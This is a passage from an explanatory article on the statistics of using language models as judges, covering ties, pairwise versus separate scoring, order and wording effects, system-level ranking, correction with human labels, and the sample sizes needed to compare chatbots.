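The four answers in Landesberg's test were hard to tell apart. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger model in the same family. The dataset also had a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. A company that tests its judge on easy pairs will therefore overestimate how well the judge chooses between similar answers.

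The share of the possible gain recovered also depends on the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, it ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, whose within-prompt correlation was 0.70. All five judges compared had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. Landesberg estimates that, for candidates like these, a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain.

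The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so some of the judge's apparent errors may not be errors. But the judge also recovered only 30% of the possible gain on 512 mathematics problems whose answers were either right or wrong. The correlation there was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts. In a pilot where one model wrote all four answers, as a company's chatbot would, the judge recovered only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

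### Tied scores

The formula for a correct order assumes that scores can take any value, but GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. About two thirds of the pairs in Landesberg's main test were tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. When two scores differed, the order was right 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

One remedy is to score each answer several times and average the results. In a trial on 500 prompts, five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the two leading answers, and only if they were close, kept most of that gain in simulation, with 51.0% accuracy from 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

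Another remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model has already computed for each. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. In their illustration, 5 is the most likely score for both answers, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31, which breaks the tie. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without first explaining its reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those.

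Asking the judge to reason first often made its scores worse, because its probabilities then tended to concentrate on one score, which erased slight preferences. A finer scale did not eliminate GPT-4o's ties either. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 20% of pairs.

### Asking which answer is better

The judge can also see both answers at once and choose between them. Landesberg compared this pairwise method with scoring each answer separately, using GPT-5 for both methods on 7,000 pairs.

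| Method | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct choice, with ties allowed | 3.9% | 61.2% |

Much of the gain came from pairs that had tied when GPT-5 scored each answer separately. The reference preferred one answer in 3,662 of these pairs, and GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. Accuracy rose with the size of the gap, as the formula predicts, from 66.3% on the smallest gaps to 94.1% on the largest.

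These recovery figures are too high to expect in ordinary use, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Choosing between two answers is also easier than finding the best of four. On prompts with four answers, direct choices raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had a verdict for every pair. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for each prompt, separate scores had higher recovery than direct choices. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, recovery was 26.2% for scores and 12.3% for choices. With GPT-5, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they do not support a general rule that direct choices are better. The choices also used more than twice as much text.

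The judge's ability may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better when it compared answers directly, while smaller models often did better when they scored answers one at a time. They suggest that a judge has to be more capable to make use of two answers at once.

### What a forced choice does to the variance

In Messing's ideology experiment, three judges assessed 150 items with five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for a total of 54,000 calls per method. Differences between items mattered far less for choices than for ratings. Most of the variance in choices came from judges and chance.

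| Source of variance | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items in the same category | 72.4% | 13.1% |
| Overall differences between judges | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular items | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Residual variation | 9.1% | 31.4% |

A forced choice between two responses doesn't record how much they differ. A response counts as one win whether it is slightly more conservative than the other or far more conservative. When two responses are nearly equal, a slight bias in the judge barely changes a rating but can reverse a choice. Adding a second and third judge is therefore more useful for choices than for ratings.

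The table doesn't show that choices are less accurate, because each column breaks down a different total. The two set-ups also used different questions, which may explain part of the contrast.

In Messing's simulations, ratings and direct choices between answers did about equally well when judges used the scale properly. When judges bunched their ratings near the middle or used coarser scales, ratings got worse but choices held steady. When the fault was rare, yes-or-no verdicts on single answers produced a Kendall's tau of 0.06, compared with 0.73 for choices. Messing recommends ratings when judges are well calibrated and the scale has at least seven points, because ratings cost a third as much as choices. When calibration is poor or a yes-or-no fault is rare, Messing recommends choices.

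### The order on the page and the wording of the question

Asking a judge to choose between two answers introduces an error that scoring them separately does not, because the judge must read one answer first. This order effect was small in Messing's experiment, at 0.5% of the variance in choices, but it can be much larger.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured it alongside other causes of changing verdicts, using more than a million judgements from six judge models. They gave each judge the same pair under many wordings of the instructions, in both orders, and repeated each combination. Their measure of variation is the probability that two verdicts on a pair disagree when the wording and order vary at random. It splits into four parts:

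total disagreement = wording + order + interaction of wording and order + repeated calls

The interaction between wording and answer order covers cases where one wording makes the judge favour the first answer and another makes it favour the second. In one comparison of four judges, repeated calls accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, while answer order had the largest share for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A company using Qwen3.6 would therefore gain most from repeating the call, while one using Claude Haiku 4.5 would gain most from swapping the order of the answers.

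Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it less sensitive to wording. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's sampling temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but disagreement due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. If a judge chooses A 60% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with another, then at a temperature of 0 it will always choose A with the first and B with the second, so its verdict will be repeatable but depend entirely on the wording.

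An uncorrected calculation would have missed this increase in sensitivity to wording. With few calls per wording, chance makes the verdicts differ between wordings even if the wording has no effect. Feng and colleagues checked this by giving identical instructions different labels. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected figure for wording was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Their corrected estimate, which uses agreement between separate calls, was −0.005. For Qwen, the uncorrected figure was 0.055 at both temperatures because the fall in random variation offset the rise in sensitivity.

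### What to do when the two orders disagree

The usual safeguard against a judge's preference for one position is to ask it twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. Suppose A is better by 0.5 points, σ is 1, and the judge adds 1 point to whichever answer it reads first. It chooses A 86% of the time when A comes first and 36% of the time when B does, so a single call in random order is right 61% of the time.

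Two calls, one in each order, both favour A 31% of the time, both favour B 9% of the time, and conflict the other 60%. If the company treats conflicts as ties, 77% of its decisions are right, but it decides only 40% of pairs. If it tosses a coin instead, its accuracy over all pairs is 61%, the same as for a single call.

A better method is to average the strength of the judge's preference over both orders, then turn the average into a verdict. The extra point helps A in one order and B in the other, so it cancels out, and the accuracy is 69%. Wang and colleagues describe this method for judge models whose probabilities are available.

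The rule for ties can change the conclusion of an experiment. Feng and colleagues collected votes in groups of four, two with the answers in each order, and counted a two-two split as a tie. Qwen produced more ties at a temperature of 0. A coin toss gets half of the ties right on average, while making no decision gets none right. The choice between these rules changed the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points, even though the votes were the same. An accuracy figure for pairwise verdicts therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the tie rule and the number of ties.

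### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge who compares three or more answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best answer among those three. Statisticians call such preferences intransitive. Separate scores can't produce such a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

Noise alone produces many such cycles. If three answers are equally good and each choice is a coin toss, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts, or 25%, are cycles. If the answers are 0.5 points apart and σ is 1, as in the earlier example, the share is still about 20%. These cycles become rarer as the company repeats each comparison and takes the majority.

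Other cycles survive repetition. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer wins on two of three criteria:

| Answer | Honesty | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on clarity and brevity, C beats B on honesty and brevity, and A beats C on honesty and clarity. The judge makes no random errors here, so more calls would only confirm the cycle. To get an order, the company has to decide how much each criterion counts. A judge that ranks all the answers in one call, as in the study by Ji and colleagues, can't return a cycle either, but its ranking doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

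### Unanimous judges and a single human vote

Human votes are the usual standard for checking a judge's choices, but a single vote is also noisy. Suppose that when twelve judge models all prefer the same answer in a battle (a vote between two answers), a human voter agrees with them only 60% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or they may be right about what most people prefer, but people's preferences are divided.

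Both readings fit the 60% figure. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, a panel that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random voter 60% of the time, and no panel could do better. If people split 75 to 25, the same figure would mean the panel picked the majority's favourite in only 70% of battles, because 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. In that case the judges must share a bias. If twelve judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, only about one in 26,000 of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

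There is evidence for both explanations. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Self-preference would not by itself make twelve different models agree, since each would favour its own answers, but a shared preference for certain kinds of presentation could. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often reversed its choice after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In a separate test, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its judgements.

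Human votes vary too. In the MT-Bench data that Wang and colleagues used, people agreed unanimously on only 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons (62%). The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes two odd votes in which a leading model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A strong judge model flagged both as unlike what most users would choose, and removing them from a set of 57,477 votes changed which system came first.

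A second vote on each battle would distinguish the two readings in the invented example. Two random voters agree 52% of the time if people split 60 to 40 (0.6² + 0.4²), and 62.5% of the time if they split 75 to 25. About 400 battles with two votes each would be enough to detect the difference. Adding more judge models would not help, because the twelve already agree. If the split were 60 to 40, a wrong order would also matter less to the company, since two users in five would prefer the other answer anyway.

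## Can a judge that is unreliable on single outputs still rank systems correctly?

A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know which one gives better answers on average. Its judge can misjudge many single answers and still rank the chatbots correctly, provided its mistakes don't favour one over the other.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

In an invented example, chatbot A deserves an average score 0.2 points higher than chatbot B's. Single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, which includes variation across prompts, answers and judgements. Averaging the scores of n independently drawn outputs from each chatbot gives each average a standard deviation of 1.5 / √n. Using this figure as σ in the previous section's formula for ordering two answers gives the chance of ranking the chatbots correctly.

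The last column of the table adds a bias. The judge takes 0.3 points off every answer from A, for instance because A writes shorter answers.

| Outputs per chatbot | Right order, no bias | Right order, bias of 0.3 against A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 48% |
| 100 | 83% | 32% |
| 400 | 97% | 17% |
| 1,600 | over 99% | 3% |

Without the bias, a judge that barely beats a coin toss on one pair of outputs nearly always ranks the two chatbots correctly after 400 pairs. With the bias, the judge measures a gap of 0.1 points in B's favour, and a larger sample only makes its estimate of this wrong gap more precise. At 1,600 outputs, the company would choose the worse chatbot 97% of the time.

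A judge can also misrank systems that it treats exactly the same way. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that constant judge behaviour is enough to recover a ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this follows from the formula behind the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems and Youden's J is positive, the system with the higher true pass rate also has the higher reported pass rate.

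Now suppose that poor answers deserve 0 points, middling answers 1 and excellent answers 2. The judge scores poor and excellent answers correctly, but it gives 2 points to 60% of middling answers and 1 point to the rest, so middling answers get 1.6 points on average. Half of chatbot A's answers are excellent and half are poor, for a true average of 1.0. Chatbot B's answers are 90% middling and 10% poor, for a true average of 0.9. The judge gives A an average of 1.0 and B an average of 1.44. It scores both chatbots' answers in the same way, but B writes more of the middling answers that it overrates, so collecting more data will not correct the order.

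### BLEU and human ratings of translations

Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem since the 2000s. BLEU, an automatic score introduced in 2002, rates a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a human reference translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular contest, called a shared task, to find the automatic scores that best match human ratings.

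BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems translating into English but below 0.5 for single sentences, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019). In one of Wei's examples, a good translation about the closure of two factories scored 0.066 because it paraphrased the reference. A two-word sentence that left a person's name in Chinese characters scored 0.707, although people rated it very poorly.

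Wei's analysis of Chinese-to-English translations suggests that BLEU mainly identifies good ones. It gives high scores to near copies of the reference, which are almost always good, but its scores for bad and average translations overlap heavily. BLEU can still rank systems correctly if the better ones produce more near copies.

Even at the system level, a metric can correlate highly with human ratings and still put many pairs of systems in the wrong order. For 11 German-to-English systems, Wei reports a correlation of 0.92 but a Kendall's tau of only 0.56, which means that BLEU ordered 12 of the 55 pairs wrongly. BLEU also favoured some kinds of system over others. Earlier research cited by Wei found that it matched human ratings poorly for rule-based translation systems, and that leaving those systems out raised the correlation.

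### Why the choice of systems affects the correlation

How well a judge seems to rank systems depends partly on how different the systems are. Let V be the variance of the systems' true averages, B the variance of the judge's biases towards individual systems, and E the noise variance of a single score. If the biases are unrelated to quality, the covariance between the judge's averages and the true ones is V. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

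system-level correlation = √(V / (V + B + E / n))

Scoring more outputs per system reduces only E / n. The next table uses invented figures, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the noise, as before, and 0.2 for the judge's biases. The two groups differ only in how far apart the systems' true averages are.

| Outputs per system | Diverse systems (standard deviation 0.5) | Similar systems (standard deviation 0.1) |
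|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0.93 | 0.45 |

The same judge looks excellent on the diverse systems and poor on the similar ones. A single outlier can also inflate the correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) adds one extreme point to a small set of noisy, hypothetical scores, which raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. A developer who wants to compare two versions of one model therefore learns little from a correlation that includes much weaker systems.

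### Four ways to group the scores

A correlation between a judge and people can also refer to different things. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish the system level from three ways of correlating scores for single outputs:

| Grouping | Scores that are correlated | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|
| System level | Each system's average | The judge ranks systems much as people do |
| No grouping | All outputs pooled | The judge agrees with people about prompts, answers or both |
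| By item | Different systems' outputs for one prompt, then averaged over prompts | The judge can choose between answers to the same prompt |
| By system | One system's outputs for all prompts, then averaged over systems | The judge can find a system's weaker answers |

Grouping by item gives the within-prompt correlation from the previous section. The choice of grouping can change which automatic score looks best, as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) showed with WMT's 2024 English-to-German data. One of the 26 scores in the contest was a control computed from the source sentence alone. It gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so it could not tell one system from another. With all outputs pooled, it still came 13th, ahead of BLEU in 22nd place, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. When outputs were grouped by item, it had a correlation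 of zero and shared last place.

WMT traditionally grouped single-sentence scores by item, pooled them in 2021, and used all three groupings in 2022. It also had to decide how to treat ties, which became common as translations improved. In the English-to-German data from 2022, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of the pairs that Deutsch and colleagues examined, mostly because neither had errors. Their proposed measure counts a correctly predicted tie as a success, unlike the existing versions of Kendall's tau.

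For whole systems, the WMT contests of 2024 and 2025 used soft pairwise accuracy, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, report. This measure takes into account how clearly the data separate two systems. For each pair, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value, the probability of a lead at least as large as the first system's if it were really no better. The value is near 0 when the first system is clearly ahead, 0.5 when the two are level, and near 1 when it is clearly behind. A second test does the same with the automatic scores, and

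soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |human p-value − automatic p-value|

If the human p-value is 0.02, an automatic p-value of 0.10 scores 0.92 and one of 0.90 scores 0.12. If the automatic scores show a clear winner where people see a draw, the result is about 0.5. Gao, Sicilia and Shi regard the measure as a heuristic, since p-values do not measure the size of a difference. When the organisers ranked the translation systems themselves in 2025, they compared them on the same source texts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the score differences.

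### The case for optimism about judge models

People have had the same hope for judge models as for BLEU. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a widely repeated observation that judges can disagree with people on many items and still rank systems similarly, and traces it to two studies. One of them, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2025), compared 48 judge set-ups by how closely their system rankings matched a leaderboard based on human preferences. The quality of a judge's single verdicts could differ from the quality of its rankings. According to *JuStRank*, tests on single responses miss a judge's bias for or against particular systems because they ignore which system wrote each response.

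The other study, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used 12 judge models to rank 18 systems and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. On a set of demanding prompts called Arena Hard, the best judges closely matched that ranking. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3.1-70B, choosing between pairs of answers, all reached a Spearman's rho (the correlation between two sets of ranks) of 0.93 or 0.94. The weakest judge, an early 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, reached 0.28.

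Averaging a judge's scores was not always the best way to rank systems. When Llama-3.1-70B scored each answer separately on another prompt set, Alpaca Eval, a simple average per system gave a rho of 0.56. Turning each pair of scores for the same prompt into a win or a loss raised it to 0.88. Smaller judges like this one gave most answers very similar scores, so the systems' averages were also very similar, but the comparisons kept the slight differences within each prompt. For Mixtral-8x7B on Arena Hard, however, the simple average did much better, with a rho of 0.67 compared with 0.27 for wins and losses.

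Gao, Liu and colleagues also tested how well the judges ordered similar systems. They kept only pairs that human votes had clearly ordered, with no overlap between the 95% intervals of the two Arena ratings, and then lowered the maximum rating difference allowed. Agreement with the human ranking fell sharply for almost all judges. With GPT-4o on Alpaca Eval, tau, which is 100 for perfect agreement, fell by 25 points once the systems' ratings differed by about 40 points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 56% of Arena battles. People could tell these systems apart given enough votes, so the drop is a weakness of the automatic ranking.

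Judges' accuracy on single verdicts poorly predicted how well they would rank systems. On one dataset, Gao, Liu and colleagues ranked the judges once by their accuracy on single pairs and once by how well they ranked systems. The prompts, systems and human votes were the same both times, but the two rankings of judges differed substantially. A company that needs a ranking should test its judge on rankings, preferably of systems that are as similar to each other as the ones it has to compare.

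The same difficulty appears in evaluations of search engines. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that judge models had limited ability to detect small but statistically significant differences between search systems. The judges also favoured search systems that used language models. Balog and colleagues cite a case reported by Clarke and Dietz in which a system built to exploit this bias came fifth under automatic evaluation and 28th under human assessment.

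In the extreme case, a ranking measures only how closely each system resembles the judge. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, a keyword-based method of ranking search results. If an evaluator defines the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 gets a perfect score regardless of what users think of those results.

### Han and Kim's test on 4,000 battles

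Han and Kim tested the optimistic view by having five judges assess battles on which people had already voted. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before requesting the judges' main verdicts. Two judges were larger models from Anthropic, and the other three were low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each judge assessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems, once with the answers in each order. If the two verdicts conflicted, Han and Kim counted a tie.

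They predicted that the median kappa with the human votes would be below 0.6 but that the median tau between the system rankings would be above 0.8. Kappa was low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. The human votes showed a statistically significant preference within 23 pairs of systems. The last column of the table gives the number of these pairs for which the judge's verdicts also showed a significant preference, and how often it was for the same system.

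| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Significant preferences that matched the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
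| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

A judge can agree poorly with single votes and still produce nearly the human ranking, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did. The low kappas make the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because Han and Kim left out battles in which the voter had declared a tie. Every tie from a judge therefore counted as a disagreement, and judges tied on 12% to 22% of battles. But Luna had a poor kappa and produced a nearly useless ranking, and without the human votes nobody could have told which judges would rank the systems well.

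The direction of each judge's preferences helps to explain the difference. Human voters ranked systems from Google and OpenAI in the first four places and Anthropic's in the last three. Compared with the voters, Haiku and Flash-Lite favoured Google's and OpenAI's systems and marked down Anthropic's, which widened the gaps between systems without changing much of the order. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than people did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so its preferences worked against the human order. Opus and Sonnet also favoured Anthropic's systems, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, whereas people ranked it seventh.

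Part of what looks like bias in Haiku and Flash-Lite may be consistency. If 60% of people prefer one system's answers, and those answers are usually the majority's favourites, a judge that always recognised the favourite would choose that system in more than 60% of battles. Its scores would differ from the voters' even though it had no bias of its own. This explanation doesn't work for Luna, because its preferences ran against the majority's.

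More verdicts helped only the judges that already tended to favour the system people preferred. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems in which people preferred one system in at least 60% of battles. They repeatedly sampled verdicts on each pair to find the smallest sample size that matched the human preference at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on 8 of them. Sonnet failed to reach 95% on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. These pairs either resemble those in the last column of the first table or are ones where the judge rated the two systems nearly equal.

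With only nine systems, the rankings are a coarse measure. A tau of 0.89 differs from one of 0.67 by the order of four pairs, and the human votes did not establish a clear order for 10 of the 33 pairs compared directly. Every judge's observed tau was also compatible with a model in which its disagreements with the voters were random. Only the preferences for particular providers' systems show that some of the errors were systematic.

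### What agreement between providers adds

A company without human votes might repeat its comparison with a judge from another provider and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges. On average, a single judge's significant preferences matched the human preference 80% of the time, and significant preferences shared by two judges matched it 90% of the time. The 95% interval for the improvement was 5 to 19 percentage points.

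The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human preference on 22 of 23 pairs and were wrong on the same pair, so requiring them to agree didn't catch the error. Luna shared a preference with either of them on only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those were right. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku would therefore have lost 15 of Haiku's conclusions without improving accuracy.

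Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that a result is right. Without human votes, agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite would look the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. The majority vote of all five judges didn't help either, as its tau was lower than that of the best two judges.

The three low-cost judges also tended to disagree with the voters on the same battles. All three opposed the human vote in 15.8% of the battles where none of them declared a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Each battle had only one vote, so Han and Kim could not separate shared bias from unusual votes. Unusual votes probably explain a good part of the overlap, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion once many votes were combined for each pair of systems.

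Luna's poor result may not be typical of the model, because it ran with reasoning turned off while Opus and Sonnet ran with a low level of reasoning. The benefit of a second provider depends entirely on Luna's errors. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results. Arena votes record which answer people liked, not which was correct. Opus and Sonnet may have matched the votes less well than Haiku because larger models give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but the study did not test this.

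### Correcting the ranking with a few human labels

Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. The labels can also correct the judge's measured gap between two systems. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, combines a small sample that people have scored with a large one that only the judge has scored:

corrected gap = λ × judge's gap on the unlabelled prompts + (human gap − λ × judge's gap) on the labelled prompts

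The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. In an invented continuation of the first example, the judge scores both chatbots on 2,000 unlabelled prompts and puts A behind by 0.10 points. On another 200 prompts, people put A ahead by 0.22 and the judge puts it behind by 0.08. With λ = 1, the corrected gap is −0.10 + (0.22 + 0.08) = 0.20, which puts A ahead. Because the labelled and unlabelled prompts come from the same population, the judge's bias cancels out on average for any fixed λ. Like the Rogan-Gladen correction of a failure rate, the method corrects the overall result but not the verdicts on single outputs.

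The method saves labels only if the judge's scores contain information about the human ones. Let H be the human score difference between the two systems on one prompt, and F the judge's. When unlabelled prompts are plentiful, nearly all the remaining noise comes from the labelled part, whose variance per prompt is

Var(H − λF) = Var(H) − 2λ × Cov(H, F) + λ² × Var(F)

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(H, F) / Var(F). It then equals Var(H) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between H and F, so the share of labels saved is ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and one of 0.7 saves 49%. A negative correlation also helps, because λ can be negative.

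Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six WMT datasets. They treated the human scores for the full datasets as the truth, then pretended to have only 20 to 200 per comparison. One of the automatic scores was GEMBA, which uses a language model as the judge. The 95% intervals based on GEMBA alone were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true gap. After correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human scores alone. In simulations with very few labels, the usual normal-theory test gave too many false alarms, and a test based on random reshuffling was more reliable.

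Correcting a judge's scores with human labels changes which judge is most useful. Without correction, a judge that is often wrong on single outputs may still rank systems correctly, as long as its errors favour no system. To reduce the number of human labels needed for a corrected ranking, the judge has to track people's preferences between two systems on each prompt, though a constant bias does no harm. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi ranked automatic scores by the average share of labels they would save, the order was closer to rankings of those scores based on single translations than to rankings based on whole systems.

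### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of human labels needed. They also showed that a judge's bias can distort a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate.

An invented example shows where the half comes from. A system and a judge each answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and make independent errors. The evaluator marks the system right whenever it agrees with the judge. They disagree on 18% of questions. The system is wrong on half of these and the judge is wrong on the other half, so the evaluator cannot tell from a disagreement which of them made the mistake. The squared correlation between the judge's mark and the truth is 0.39, so the saving is 39%.

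If the judge and the system are both 99% accurate, the saving rises to 49%, just under the limit. If the judge is 99% accurate and the system 90%, nearly every disagreement between them is the system's mistake, and the saving is 90%. If the system stays at 90% but the judge is only 80% accurate, the saving falls to 17%.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even fewer human labels than the theoretical limit allows. The limit matters most for evaluations of the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than the models themselves. In that case, a company that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge should expect to need at least 500 with one.

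## How many prompts and repeated answers does a comparison need?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the company draws separate outputs from each chatbot. In a paired comparison, the company gives both chatbots the same prompts and subtracts one chatbot's score from the other's on each prompt. It can usually reach the same certainty with fewer prompts this way, because some prompts are hard for any system and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

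### The standard error of a paired difference

Let D be chatbot A's score minus chatbot B's on one prompt, with one answer from each. By the law of total variance, the variance of D is the sum of two parts. V_prompt is the variance of the expected difference across prompts, and it is zero if A leads B by the same amount on every prompt. V_answer is the variance of the difference when both chatbots answer the same prompt repeatedly, averaged over prompts, so it includes the answer noise of both.

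Averaging K answers per prompt from each chatbot divides V_answer by K but leaves V_prompt alone. Averaging over N independent prompts then divides both parts by N, which gives

standard error = √((V_prompt + V_answer / K) / N)

In an invented test with 500 pass-or-fail prompts, V_prompt is 0.04 and V_answer is 0.20. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

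| Answers per prompt | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

Collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one halves the smallest significant difference, and further answers reduce it only slightly. Adding new prompts reduces both parts of the variance. If the company collected 5,000 answers by using 5,000 prompts once each instead of 500 prompts ten times each, the smallest significant difference would be 1.4 points instead of 2.1.

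Repeats are therefore worthwhile only when good prompts are scarce or expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of repeats is

K = √((V_answer / V_prompt) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of one more pair of answers))

If writing a scenario costs 20 times as much as collecting and judging a pair of answers, K is √(5 × 20), or 10.

The table doesn't give the size of a difference that the company can expect to detect. If the true difference were exactly 2.1 points, the test with ten answers per prompt would find it significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference d has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the company needs

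N = 7.84 × (V_prompt + V_answer / K) / d²

Detecting a 2-point difference would take 1,176 prompts with ten answers each, or 4,704 prompts with one answer each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for planning such comparisons.

### How much pairing and repeats help on real tests

Wang measured these quantities by comparing every pair of models, more than 100,000 in all, on tests whose answers are right or wrong. HumanEval, an older test of 164 programming problems, shows how much the analysis can matter. The figures are for models that solve about half the problems.

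| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the variance from prompt difficulty that the models share, and averaging repeated answers removes most of the answer noise. Both sources of variance are large, so using only one method leaves much of the total variance in place.

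On most tests, accuracy alone predicted the total noise of a paired comparison with one answer per question. If two similar models get a share p of N questions right, the standard error of their difference is roughly √(p(1 − p) / N). Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same chance u of getting a given question right. V_prompt is then zero, and V_answer is the average of 2u(1 − u). If u follows a particular U-shaped beta distribution, with most questions either very easy or very hard for the models, this average is exactly p(1 − p). At an accuracy of 60% it is 0.24, the same as the total in the invented example. A reader can therefore put a rough error bar on a published comparison without access to the individual answers.

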